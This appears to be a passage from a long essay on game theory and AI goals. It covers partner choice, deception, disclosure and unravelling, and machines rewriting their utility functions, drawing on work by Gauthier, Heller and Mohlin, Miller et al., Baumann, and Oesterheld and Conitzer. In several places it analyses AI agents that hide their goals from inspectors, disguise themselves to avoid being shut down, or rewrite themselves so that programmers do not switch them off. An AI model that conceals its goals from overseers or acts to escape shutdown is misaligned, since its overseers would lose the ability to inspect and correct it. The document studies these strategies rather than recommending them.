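In these models, players meet by chance or circumstance. People who can see each other's preferences can also use them to choose partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies populations in which players may leave their partners. A set of pairings is stable only if no two players would both prefer to leave their current partners for each other.

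Choosing partners makes a large difference to people who are unconditionally generous. Suppose some players in the prisoner's dilemma care only about the pair's total payoff. They always cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector. If pairs are random, a selfish player who meets a generous one defects and gets 5. But if players can choose their partners, two generous players with selfish partners will leave them for each other, because each then belongs to a pair with a total of 6 instead of 5. The generous players end up together and get 3 each, while the selfish players are left with each other and get 1 each.

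Wang and Wu proved that selfish players do at least as well as every other type if selfish partners have an equilibrium that achieves the largest possible total payoff. The partners may use a shared random signal to coordinate. In games without such an equilibrium, like the prisoner's dilemma, another type can outdo selfish players.

Caring only about the total has its own weakness. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, the largest total is 10, split 8 to 2. If both partners are selfish, the one getting 2 will switch moves, and they end up with 3 each. Someone who cares only about the total will accept 2 every time, so a shrewder partner can keep taking the 8.

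Wang and Wu found two kinds of preferences that avoid both problems. "Morally constrained selfish" players insist on the largest total payoff, then want as much of it as possible for themselves. Two of them can take turns in the better role and average 5 each. "Parochial efficient" players get satisfaction only from partners who share their preferences, and with those partners they want the largest total payoff. When preferences are visible, each of these types earns at least as much as any rival type, however common the rival is. When preferences are hidden, this holds only for the parochial type.

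Parochial players care about their partners' preferences for their own sake. Cinque would have responded to any evidence of Tanya's output, but a parochial player would turn away a paperclip maximiser even if it could prove that it would make the right moves. A population of parochial players is therefore a goal-reading environment, and it can arise through ordinary competition, without anyone setting out to punish a particular goal. These players would also turn away an ordinary hired worker who made paperclips for a wage. Someone who wanted paperclips could do business there only by sending a delegate with parochial preferences.

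Delegates can also make preferences matter less. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people whose preferences are hidden but who act through AI agents that others can identify. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can also defect. A conditional cooperator who sees that the other side is using a moral AI can safely cooperate. This can produce cooperation even when conditional cooperators are too rare to sustain it by themselves. But selfish people can also see the moral AI and exploit it. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the selfish person gets 5 and the moral AI's user gets 0. Over time, conditional cooperators become rarer, and eventually nobody wants the moral AI.

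Ao and Wu show that if people can see which AI someone uses and refuse to deal with them, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including the selfish, adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Everyone earns the same, so conditional cooperators no longer decline. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, and the model doesn't guarantee that people will reach the better one. If they do, they treat a selfish person exactly like a conditional cooperator, because they look only at what that person's AI is able to do.

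## Partial reading, concealment and voluntary disclosure

Most models of visible preferences assume that each player can see exactly what the other wants, but real readers make mistakes. Suppose the factory owner in Lyon buys a cheaper tool that correctly flags 70 percent of enthusiasts, the programs that want paperclips for their own sake, and wrongly flags 20 percent of hirelings. If the owner cuts the power to every flagged program, an enthusiast makes 3 million paperclips on average and a hireling makes 8 million. The enthusiast still fails the payment test, and would pass only if the tool flagged hirelings at least as often as enthusiasts.

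The owner in this example reacts to the tool mechanically. When both sides read each other and choose how to respond, which accuracy matters depends on the game.

### Gauthier's translucent people

The philosopher David Gauthier worked out one such condition in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which argues that self-interested people have reason to be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave the prisoner's dilemma a central place because each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating themselves. In Tanya and Cinque's game, she gains 3 or 4 if he cooperates and loses 1 or 2 by cooperating herself.

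Gauthier compared two kinds of people. Straightforward maximisers always do what serves their interests best at the time, so they defect. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return, and defect against everyone else. The two kinds can have exactly the same goals but follow different policies, so a paperclip maximiser could be either.

Constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward maximisers if everyone were transparent, because they would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them, but they would do worse if everyone were opaque. Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

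He used payoffs of 0 for being exploited, 1/3 if both defect, 2/3 if both cooperate and 1 for exploiting someone. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit a constrained one. In all other cases both players defect. The average payoffs are then:

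- Constrained: 1/3 + rp × 1/3 − (1 − r)q × 1/3
- Straightforward: 1/3 + rq × 2/3

Constrained maximisers do better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Dividing by rq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population is constrained, successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation.

Suppose each person reads the other correctly with probability a, independently of whether the other reads them correctly. Two constrained maximisers then recognise each other with probability p = a². A straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one by reading them correctly while being misread, which has probability q = a(1 − a). The ratio p/q is therefore a/(1 − a).

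| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |

Constrained maximisers have the most trouble when they are rare, because they seldom meet anyone worth recognising.

Gauthier agreed that opaque people would do even better by appearing constrained without being so. But translucent people who fake the disposition will often fail, and q already includes the cases where they succeed. He also argued that constrained maximisers gain more than straightforward maximisers if everyone gets better at reading people. Straightforward maximisers become better at finding victims, but are also easier to spot, while better reading helps both parties when two constrained maximisers meet.

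This reply works less well if people get better at faking instead. If half the population is constrained and better faking reduces everyone's accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, straightforward maximisers do better than constrained ones.

### When a small chance of being read is enough

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, who proved that only efficient behaviour can be stable when preferences are fully visible, also studied players who see each other's preferences only some of the time. If preferences are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. In any other outcome, a newcomer who cared only about the material payoff could switch to a better move, and the other players could not tell that the newcomer's preferences were different. Every strict equilibrium, in which switching always makes a player worse off, is also stable when preferences are never visible.

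These conclusions mostly still hold when the chance of being read is close to zero or one, except that any chance of being read, however small, can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable.

For example, suppose pairs of neighbours decide whether to help dig a drainage ditch. If both dig, each gets 4. If neither digs, each gets 1. If only one digs, the digger gets 0 and the other gets 3. Nobody digs, and nobody would gain by starting alone. Then a few newcomers arrive who don't care which outcome they get, and who happen to dig only when they recognise another newcomer. Each recognises the other with probability s, independently. When two newcomers meet, each gets on average

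4s² + 3s(1 − s) + (1 − s)² = 1 + s + 2s².

This is more than 1 for any positive s. With everyone else, the newcomers stay indoors and get 1, as the residents do. So even if the newcomers recognise each other only one percent of the time, they do slightly better than the residents and become more common.

The example works because a lone digger helps the other neighbour more than digging costs. Suppose instead that each neighbour gets 2 if both dig, 1 if neither does and nothing if only one does. Two newcomers who meet then average 1 − 2s + 3s² each, which is more than 1 only if s is above two thirds, because otherwise one of them too often digs alone.

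Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's players either see each other's preferences perfectly or don't see them at all. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if players instead see almost uninformative evidence of those preferences, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often they see it. An occasional clear view of someone's preferences can therefore matter more than constant vague evidence. Suppose one neighbour in a hundred is a newcomer, and that 51 percent of newcomers and 49 percent of residents wear boots. Only about one percent of the people in boots are newcomers, so a newcomer who digs whenever a neighbour wears boots will nearly always dig alone.

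### A taste that a rival sees only sometimes

In the bottled-water duopoly, Tanya earned $16 when she wanted only profit, and up to $18 when she visibly enjoyed selling more. Now suppose Cinque sees her taste with probability s and otherwise assumes that she wants only profit. She doesn't know which has happened. If her taste makes her produce d units more than her usual 4, he cuts his output by d/2 when he sees it, and her average profit is

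16 + 2sd − (1 − s/2)d².

For any positive s, a small enough d earns her more than $16. Her best results are:

| Chance that Cinque sees her taste | Best taste, per unit | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.00 | $18.00 |
| 50% | $1.17 | $16.33 |
| 10% | $0.21 | $16.01 |
| 0% | none | $16.00 |

There is no threshold here, but halving the chance that Tanya's taste is seen removes five sixths of the gain. If she kept the $3 taste when he saw it only half the time, she would earn about $15.51, less than with no taste.

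Heifetz and colleagues considered a rival who always sees something, but with a random error. They couldn't extend their general theorem to this case, because such games often have many equilibria close together, and it is unclear which one the players would move to. They therefore analysed a game like the duopoly in which the two products are imperfect substitutes. There, the population still does not end up caring only about profit. With our demand figures, and a rival's output lowering the price half as much as one's own, their formula puts the eventual taste at about 63 cents per unit, the same as with perfect observation.

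Heifetz and colleagues assumed that the error in reading a rival's taste has a maximum size. If it never exceeds 50 cents, a rival whose taste looks like 60 cents must have some taste for output. They note that in other models, where preferences are completely hidden, caring only about the material payoff is stable. They got results similar to their original ones when preferences were hidden in only some of the meetings, and when players could misreport their tastes but lost more payoff the bigger the lie.

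Errors without such a limit can do more damage. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows this for actions. Suppose Tanya wants only profit but chooses her output first. If Cinque sees that she has produced 6 units, he produces 3 and she earns $18. Now suppose his observation is subject to a slight error that could turn any output into any reading. If he is certain that she will produce 6, he will treat any other reading as an error and still produce 3. But then she could earn $20.25 by producing 4.5 units, so he can't be certain that she will produce 6. He can be certain only of 4, the amount she would have produced without moving first. She therefore loses the advantage of moving first, at least in equilibria where neither player randomises.

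### Cleverness as skill at deception

In all these models, agents can't affect their chance of being read. But people hide their motives, and some are better at it than others. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), this skill evolves together with preferences.

Each player has a utility function and a level of cleverness, and any utility function can go with any level. Something like the existence claim is therefore an assumption of the model, and the question is which combinations would last. Higher levels of cleverness take more resources. For example, a larger brain uses more energy, and learning to deceive leaves less time for learning other things.

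A player has some chance of deceiving a less clever opponent. If the deception succeeds, the deceiver sees what the victim wants and can make the victim believe anything about the deceiver's next move. The victim then chooses a best reply to this false belief. If the deception fails, or if the players are equally clever, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

Heller and Mohlin proved that in almost every game, a stable population must still behave efficiently, meaning that every pair gets the largest possible total payoff. They also found that if players can punish a partner who departs from efficient behaviour, that behaviour is stable exactly when the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the smallest value, among the higher levels, of a level's cost divided by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level.

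In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who tricks a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose only one higher level is available and it costs 0.9. If it deceives people 30 percent of the time, a deceiver gains 0.6 on average, which is less than the cost. Equivalently, the effective cost is 0.9/0.3 = 3, which is more than the gain of 2, so cooperation is stable. If it works 60 percent of the time, the effective cost falls to 1.5, which is less than 2, and deceivers can invade.

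When cooperation is stable, everyone stays at the lowest level of cleverness because being cleverer gains them nothing. When deception takes too little effort, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable population. In rock-paper-scissors, an exception to the theorem, players at several levels can coexist. The cleverer ones win more often, but the effort of being cleverer cancels out their winnings.

Heller and Mohlin stress that the efficiency result depends heavily on the assumption that equally clever players can read each other perfectly. Two expert liars might just as easily be unable to read each other. Victims in the model are also unusually gullible, because they never learn to distrust a convincing story. Heller and Mohlin expect that stable populations would remain stable if deception were less powerful.

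Skill at deception can weaken the connection between an agent's goal and its success. An enthusiast that can pass for a hireling will keep its factory in Lyon running. But if the disguise uses computing power or wire, the enthusiast will make slightly fewer paperclips than a hireling, which needs no disguise.

### The cost of paying attention

A visible preference helps an agent only if others respond to it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, studies a family of games that includes the duopoly. Some players have a visible degree of altruism or spite and choose a best reply to whomever they meet. The paper adds stubborn players, who make the same move whatever the other player wants.

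If working out best replies doesn't lower a player's payoff, neither thinkers nor stubborn players are certain to displace the other. But in a single game, even a tiny reduction is enough for stubborn players to win. In the duopoly, stubborn players would always produce 4 units. A thinker who met one could do no better than produce 4 as well, and would end up with a lower payoff because of the thinking.

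The result can change when players face several games. A stubborn player needs a separate rule for each game, while a thinker can use the same degree of altruism or spite in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players who faced two games over 30 rounds. When the penalty for each extra rule was large enough, altruistic or spiteful thinkers took over. In one set of simulations, a penalty of 0.0015 per rule was sufficient. This is less than one percent of what selfish players would earn in either game, but 150 times the penalty assumed for thinking. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may look unrealistically large, but argue that an agent develops a general way of thinking only once, while it has to learn and recognise each new situation separately.

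The thinkers' preferences depended on the mix of games. When games in which one player's effort helps the other were as common as games in which it hurts, the thinkers became mildly altruistic. When 90 percent of the games were of the harmful kind, they became spiteful, and their total payoff was nearly the lowest in those simulations.

A penalty for complexity can also protect an inefficient population from newcomers who cooperate only with each other. The newcomers at the ditch have to recognise their own kind and treat them differently, which is more complicated than never digging. If they make up one percent of the population and recognise each other one percent of the time, their average advantage is about 0.0001, and any larger penalty would keep them out. So even if any chance of being read can upset an equilibrium in theory, a very small chance may make no difference in practice.

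### When silence is bad news

Sometimes an agent can prove what it is like and must decide whether to do so. Suppose ten machines have safety ratings from 1 to 10, with one machine at each rating. Each can prove its rating for free, and owners treat every silent machine as if it had the average rating of the silent machines. If all ten are silent, the average is 5.5, so machines 6 to 10 would rather prove their ratings. The average of the rest is then 3, so machines 4 and 5 do the same. Machine 3 follows, then machine 2, until only machine 1 is silent and owners can infer its rating. Economists call this unravelling.

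Unravelling can expose an agent's goal even if nobody can read its code without permission. If hirelings can easily prove that they don't want paperclips for their own sake, the owner in Lyon will suspect any program that refuses inspection. The enthusiast will therefore lose its power supply even if it keeps its code private.

An agent that others know to be honest can suffer in the same way. Suppose a machine is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the machine knows which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, and the machine scores 0. An attacker who knows it is weak will destroy it, and the machine scores −10. An attacker who can't tell will only raid the surrounding fields, and the machine scores −3.

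If everyone knows that the machine can't lie, it will announce a strong castle. Silence then gives away a weak one, so the machine averages

½ × 0 + ½ × (−10) = −5.

If everyone knows that the machine might lie, nobody believes its announcements, the attacker always raids, and the machine averages −3. It would still be better off if others thought it capable of lying.

This result depends on the numbers. If the loss from a raid were 6 instead of 3, the honest machine would do better. If the castle were weak only a fifth of the time, the honest machine would average −2 and would also do better, as long as an uncertain attacker still raided.

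### Disclosure with conditions

Unravelling can stop early if proof is expensive, or if a silent agent might have no way to prove anything. It can also fail because the proof would reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over some territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. If it is, Country 2 could prove this by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

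For example, suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting a war. Country 2 wins 70 percent of the time if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, so war is worth 60 to a strong Country 2 and 20 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that its rival is strong, so it offers 20. A weak rival accepts, but a strong one refuses and they fight. If a strong Country 2 let in the inspectors, Country 1 would raise its offer to 60, but would then attack the weak point. If Country 2 lost another 15 in that attack, it would end up with 45, less than the 60 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

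DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this problem by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that reveals its private information only if the other side's device has committed to an agreed response. In this example, Country 1 could commit to giving a strong rival 70 and a weak one 20, and to leaving the weak point alone. A strong Country 2 would then get 70 instead of 60. Country 1 would average 70 instead of 68, because it would no longer fight strong rivals.

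They proved that such devices can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as that player could secure if the others kept their information secret and tried to hold the player's payoff down. These include every efficient outcome. The devices disclose nothing to a player who submits a different device, and they punish that player. The theorem resembles Tennenholtz's result for the matching program, and its devices have the same weakness, because they cooperate only with the exact devices they expect.

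DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a more flexible program based on the grounded FairBot. It usually checks whether the other programs disclose their information and cooperate, but with a small probability ε it does its part without checking everything. Shared random numbers ensure that the simulations end. A player who cheats can gain from the unchecked cases, but with ε at 0.01 the gain is at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

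A program that shows its code to prove that it will keep a bargain may also reveal any private information the code contains. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the part that makes decisions from the part that holds the secrets. Another option is to put copies of the programs in a sealed box, where they can read each other in full but report only the agreed results. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

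The information an agent keeps secret can include its final goal. A paperclip maximiser could use a conditional device to reveal its goal only to a trading partner that had committed to trade regardless of that goal. This wouldn't help against the inspector who melts the paperclips of agents that value them, if the inspector refused to make any commitment and assumed that any agent hiding its goal valued paperclips.

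## Changing one's goals in order to be trusted

An agent can also replace a goal that makes others distrust it. But a paperclip maximiser that rewrites itself to want staples will make staples from then on, so it has a good reason to keep wanting paperclips. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would protect its goals for this reason, and Bostrom agreed. Both allowed exceptions, some of which arise because other agents can see the goal.

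### Omohundro's and Bostrom's exceptions

Omohundro described three situations in which an agent might want to alter its utility function. It might care directly about what the function looks like, or storing the function might use too many resources. In the third situation, the agent faces an opponent. It could add a desire to take revenge even when doing so leaves it worse off, and show the new function to anyone thinking of attacking it. This deters only opponents who believe that the function they are shown is real. Vengeful Tanya kept her bicycle in much the same way, except that this agent makes itself vengeful on purpose.

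Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added cases of agents that change their goals under pressure. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products. A system that had lost a war might accept new goals that kept part of its old ones to avoid destruction. A criminal system might add respect for the law to its goals to stay out of prison. He considered such situations rare and artificial.

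In one of Bostrom's exceptions, "social signaling", others may use an agent's goals to predict how it will behave, and turn down a deal if they expect it to break its word. The agent could then make honouring its commitments a final goal and let its partners verify the change. In another, "social preferences", others have preferences about the agent's goals, and the agent may change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Only a new goal will satisfy a partner who cares about the goal itself as well as the agent's conduct.

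### How abandoning a goal can serve it

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, turned these exceptions into an argument against the every-environment claim, which they call the strong thesis. They gave three conditions under which a machine would rewrite its goals:

1. It expects the change to bring better results by the standard of its old utility function.
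2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition is enough by itself, but they thought it would rarely hold without the other two. A machine that could quickly become the most powerful agent anywhere would not need to earn anyone's trust.

Their paper opens with a story in which programmers fear their paperclip maximiser and may switch it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but it expects that its future self would break the promise once it was safe, and that the programmers would realise this. It therefore rewrites itself to value their wishes as much as paperclips. Suppose the enthusiast in Lyon did the same, and the owner let it run. It might spend part of its time on the owner's errands and make only 6 million paperclips, but without the rewrite it would have made none.

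In a published report, one of the paper's referees called the first condition contradictory. Let π be the best policy for U, and π′ the best policy for the new goal. If π′ produced more U than π, then π wasn't the best policy for U, and the machine could follow π′ while keeping its goal. Miller and colleagues answered that π′ may include the act of changing the goal. They imagined a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless the scan shows different values. The owner in Lyon has a similar tool, and would cut the power to an enthusiast that ran every errand but still wanted only paperclips.

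The referee accepted the scanner case but doubted that it supported a general conclusion. The doubt is reasonable, because if other agents respond only to a machine's policy, the machine can adopt the better policy and keep U as its goal.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had proved a result that might seem to rule out such rewrites. They studied an agent that can replace its utility function at every step. If the agent foresees the effects of a replacement and judges the future by its present utility function, all its optimal policies leave its goal essentially unchanged. A badly designed agent might behave differently, as in their example of a chess program that finds a bug letting it permanently set its utility to the maximum and then has no reason to play good chess.

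The proof assumes that an agent's self-modifications can't affect what it observes next. This assumption fails when the owner can read the agent's goals, because whether the enthusiast observes a power cut then depends on what it now wants. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cites a more general condition from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who concluded that a certain self-improving machine would rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite was useful according to its present one. The rewrite in Lyon could meet this condition, though a pointless switch to staples would not.

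### Promises, threats and blackmail

Miller and colleagues thought machines would meet many situations like this. In one, Alice would do a machine a favour if she could trust it to reward her afterwards. She refuses because the machine would have no reason to reward her once she had done the favour, like the traveller in Parfit's desert. She can trust the machine if she sees it rewrite itself to have a strong enough dislike of breaking promises. The same change would also make its threats credible.

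Miller and colleagues pointed out that reputation, which might earn a machine trust without any change to its goals, is less valuable when the machine can rewrite itself. A machine that had cheated Alice could regain the trust of later partners by installing a new dislike of cheating. It would therefore lose less by cheating, so Alice should rely less on its wish to protect its reputation. Declining to install the dislike would also look suspicious, just as silence did when machines could prove their safety ratings.

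A stubborn goal can help an agent bargain. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. But two such agents will get nothing. An agent could also deter blackmailers by visibly hating to give in to them, although it would need a definition of blackmail that excludes ordinary trade, since a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand backed by a refusal.

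The strangest example is a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies later. It rewrites itself so that green paperclips greatly harm it. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal. This works only if the enemies attack whatever the machine currently values without asking why it has those values.

### Competition and convergence

Miller and colleagues' boldest prediction concerns hyper-competitive environments, in which many machines need the same scarce resources and any machine that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. The machines all have the same technology and fail to agree on limits to the competition. Each day they meet in random pairs and play a game with an element of the prisoner's dilemma. Each machine gives a fraction p of the weight in its utility function to goals that influence others in its favour, such as loyalty to allies,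 and the rest to its other goals. A higher p brings it more resources.

If every machine sets p at 50 percent, a machine at 51 percent makes a better ally and outlives its neighbours. The others have to match it, and this competition continues until p is close to 100 percent. Miller and colleagues compared this to a city facing famine, in which Lord Voldemort offers to save the 70 percent of people who have mutilated themselves the most. Nearly everyone who wants to live then has to mutilate themselves almost to the point of death. If a single goal is best for winning resources, the surviving machines will all end up with nearly the same goal.

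The prediction depends on several assumptions:

- The environment stays hyper-competitive, and the machines never agree on a limit such as 50 percent.
- They read each other's goals accurately enough to reward a small increase in p.
- More weight on influencing others keeps bringing more resources, even when p is already high.
- No machine can win the same trust more cheaply, for example by committing itself to a policy.
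- The same goal is best everywhere, whatever goals the other machines have.

Miller and colleagues themselves doubted the last assumption. One goal might be best near a black hole and another in the space between galaxies. Aggressive machines might do well among passive ones and badly among other aggressive ones, which would lead to a stable mixture of the two, like that of hawks and selfish players in the earlier model.

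A referee also pointed out that convergence might undermine itself, because machines with the same goal would have less reason to compete. Miller and colleagues replied that this depends on the goal. Machines that all want paperclips can work together, but machines that each want their own survival remain rivals even if their code is identical.

Some of the convergence might also leave the overall mix of goals unchanged. Suppose a thousand equally powerful machines, each with a different goal, form an alliance by averaging their goals. If one of them cared only about paperclips, all thousand now give paperclips 0.1 percent of the weight, so the total weight on paperclips is the same as before. The referee called this the "conservation of preferences", but warned that it would hold only roughly. Where it does hold, the shared goal depends on the machines' original goals, so intelligence and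 competition alone don't determine it.

For the same reason, the referee thought it mattered greatly whether humans sent a machine with human values or a paperclip maximiser into such a negotiation. Miller and colleagues agreed that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risk of dangerous AI, as they state in their abstract, which Häggström reproduced in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020).

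### From wanting paperclips to hating them

A machine can also approve each of a series of rewrites and still ruin its first goal. In Miller and colleagues' example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. With some invented figures, in millions, the first machine's two decisions look like this:

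| Decision | Goal at the time | If it refuses | If it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the thumbtack maximiser | Paperclips | 20 paperclips, 20 thumbtacks; score 20 | 40 paperclips, 40 thumbtacks; score 40 |
| Adopt the third machine's goal | Half paperclips, half thumbtacks | 10 paperclips, 10 thumbtacks; score 10 | No paperclips, 100 thumbtacks; score 50 |

The machine agrees both times, and each time this is the right choice given the goal it has at the time. But its original goal was to have paperclips, and it ends up with none, when even a war would have left it with 10 million.

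To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggested that during the first rewrite, the machine should add a clause that makes it strongly averse to any later change that would be a loss under its original goal. It would then refuse the third machine's offer, because 10 million paperclips are better than none. If it added such a clause at every rewrite, it would change its goal again only when the change was acceptable under all its past goals.

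However, the clause makes the machine a less attractive ally. The thumbtack maximiser wanted a partner that valued thumbtacks as much as paperclips. Such a partner would accept the third machine's offer, but a machine with the clause would go to war for the sake of paperclips and leave the alliance with 90 million fewer thumbtacks. Miller and colleagues were also concerned that the original goal might make the new one easy to undo, which would give a thumbtack maximiser little reason to trust it.

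The same problem arises if a machine hides a virus that will later restore its old goal. Its partners will look for evidence that the change is permanent. The rewritten machine will look for the virus too, since it no longer wants its old goal back. This checking takes resources, which makes rewriting less worthwhile.

### Does this refute the orthogonality thesis?

Miller and colleagues acknowledged that their cases could be counterexamples either to the strong thesis or to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. They treated them as counterexamples to the strong thesis because whether a machine rewrites its goal usually depends on its intelligence. An unintelligent paperclip maximiser might never realise that rewriting its goal would save it.

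The existence claim holds either way. Even in Lyon, the enthusiast is highly intelligent and wants paperclips when it decides to rewrite itself, and it does so because it wants them. The combination is possible there, but it doesn't last. If the every-environment claim requires the combination to last, it is false provided that some environment puts this pressure on most goals. If it requires only that the combination can occur, the cases show that goal preservation has exceptions, which Omohundro and Bostrom had already granted.

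Whether the enthusiast becomes more competent also depends on which goal we use to judge it. The rewrite succeeds by the original goal, because it raises the number of paperclips from zero to 6 million. After the rewrite, competence means success at the new goal, and paperclips are only half of that goal. The enthusiast still makes 4 million fewer paperclips than the hireling, so it still fails the payment test, but by a smaller margin than before.

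A defender of Arbital's strong form could reply that the enthusiast should turn itself into a hireling and make all 10 million. This could work if someone paid its wages and the owner hadn't already read its old goal and cut the power. It would be like hiring a philanthropist to face the goal-reading predictor, except that the agent would be hiring its own future self.

In many of Miller and colleagues' cases, the machine could commit to a course of action without changing its goal. For example, matching programs allow a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser to cooperate while each keeps its own goal. A referee raised a similar objection based on updateless decision theory, whose followers choose the best overall policy and stick to it. Such an agent could keep its promise to Alice without coming to dislike breaking promises, so a machine might prefer to change its decision theory instead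 of its goal. Miller and colleagues left this possibility out. A commenter on *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* suggested that the honest machine defending a castle could likewise keep its goal and visibly use a random device to decide when to keep quiet about a strong castle. These remedies would not satisfy the villain with the brain scanner, who cares about the goal itself.

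### Surrogate goals

Giving up 4 million paperclips to win trust is a large sacrifice. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes a kind of rewrite that could sacrifice very little of the original goal. Alice adds a new goal V to her old utility function U, so that she now maximises U + V. V is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, which she never cared about before. If Bob wants to extort money from her, he can now threaten to make the sphere.

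Suppose Bob demands $10,000 and would otherwise have threatened to burn down Alice's house, which is worth $300,000. She gives in 70 percent of the time, and he carries out his threat whenever she refuses. On average she loses

0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $300,000 = $97,000.

If Bob threatens to make the sphere instead, and Alice is just as likely to give in, her average loss by her original goal is only $7,000. Bob still collects $7,000 on average, and he is no worse off as long as the sphere costs him no more than the fire would have. Alice benefits from having a visible goal because it lets Bob threaten something harmless instead.

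Baumann gave several conditions for this to work. The new goal should not distract Alice when nobody is threatening her, which is why it concerns an object that almost never occurs. Bob should also find it hard to attack both goals at once. If her new goal were to prevent murders, for example, a death threat would target both her old and new goals. Bob must believe that she really cares about the sphere. The change should also make threats neither more nor less attractive to him. If it helps him, he will make more of them, and if it hurts him, he may punish her by attacking what she originally valued.

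These conditions can conflict. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually infer what someone values from what they do, but Alice ideally does nothing about spheres until someone threatens her with one. She could spend money on preventing spheres to prove she cares, but this would waste resources. A machine whose code others can inspect has an advantage because it can show a goal it has never acted on. Bob may also know things about his own costs that Alice doesn't. She can allow for this by making the sphere a slightly more attractive target, but then he gains a little at her expense.

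Once Alice really hates the sphere, she has a reason to protect that goal too, by adding another surrogate or removing the first. Baumann noted that Yudkowsky had rejected the idea because of this instability. Baumann suggested that Alice could also care about keeping her new utility function. An updateless agent could avoid the problem by treating threats about spheres as seriously as threats about houses, without caring about spheres.

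### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a more general version in which the altered goals belong to delegates. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if the parties can be sure of this without knowing how their delegates would otherwise have played.

In the paper's example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. If both send armies to claim it, they fight and get −3 each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could instead tell their commissions to claim the desert, if at all, by sending a leader without an army. They could also tell each commission to act as if it would be as bad as war for both countries to send leaders, although each country would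 really get 1.

The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before. If they play it the same way, they make incompatible claims exactly when they would have gone to war, but nobody fights. For example, in the symmetric equilibrium each side makes a claim a quarter of the time, so their claims clash one time in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know how often war would have happened, and their own goals never change.

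Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that delegates never choose strictly dominated moves and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instructions must take effect only if the other country gives matching ones, because a country that sent an army against an unarmed rival would get 5 and leave the rival with −5.

Adopting even a safe improvement might not be in each party's interest. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk warned that agents might demand more once conflict became less damaging. If Bobbesia, one of the two countries, expected this from its rival, it might refuse the new instructions. It would have less reason to refuse if it could verify that the rival's demands would be the same whether or not Bobbesia adopted the instructions. The parties might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would give them a new bargaining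 problem.

Agents can get similar benefits without altering anyone's goals, even a delegate's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that bargain as they would have anyway, then replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), players commit to real actions and payments that depend on which meaningless tokens they choose. In an example based on the game of chicken, each player loses 2 instead of 9 when neither driver swerves, and no outcome is worse for anyone.

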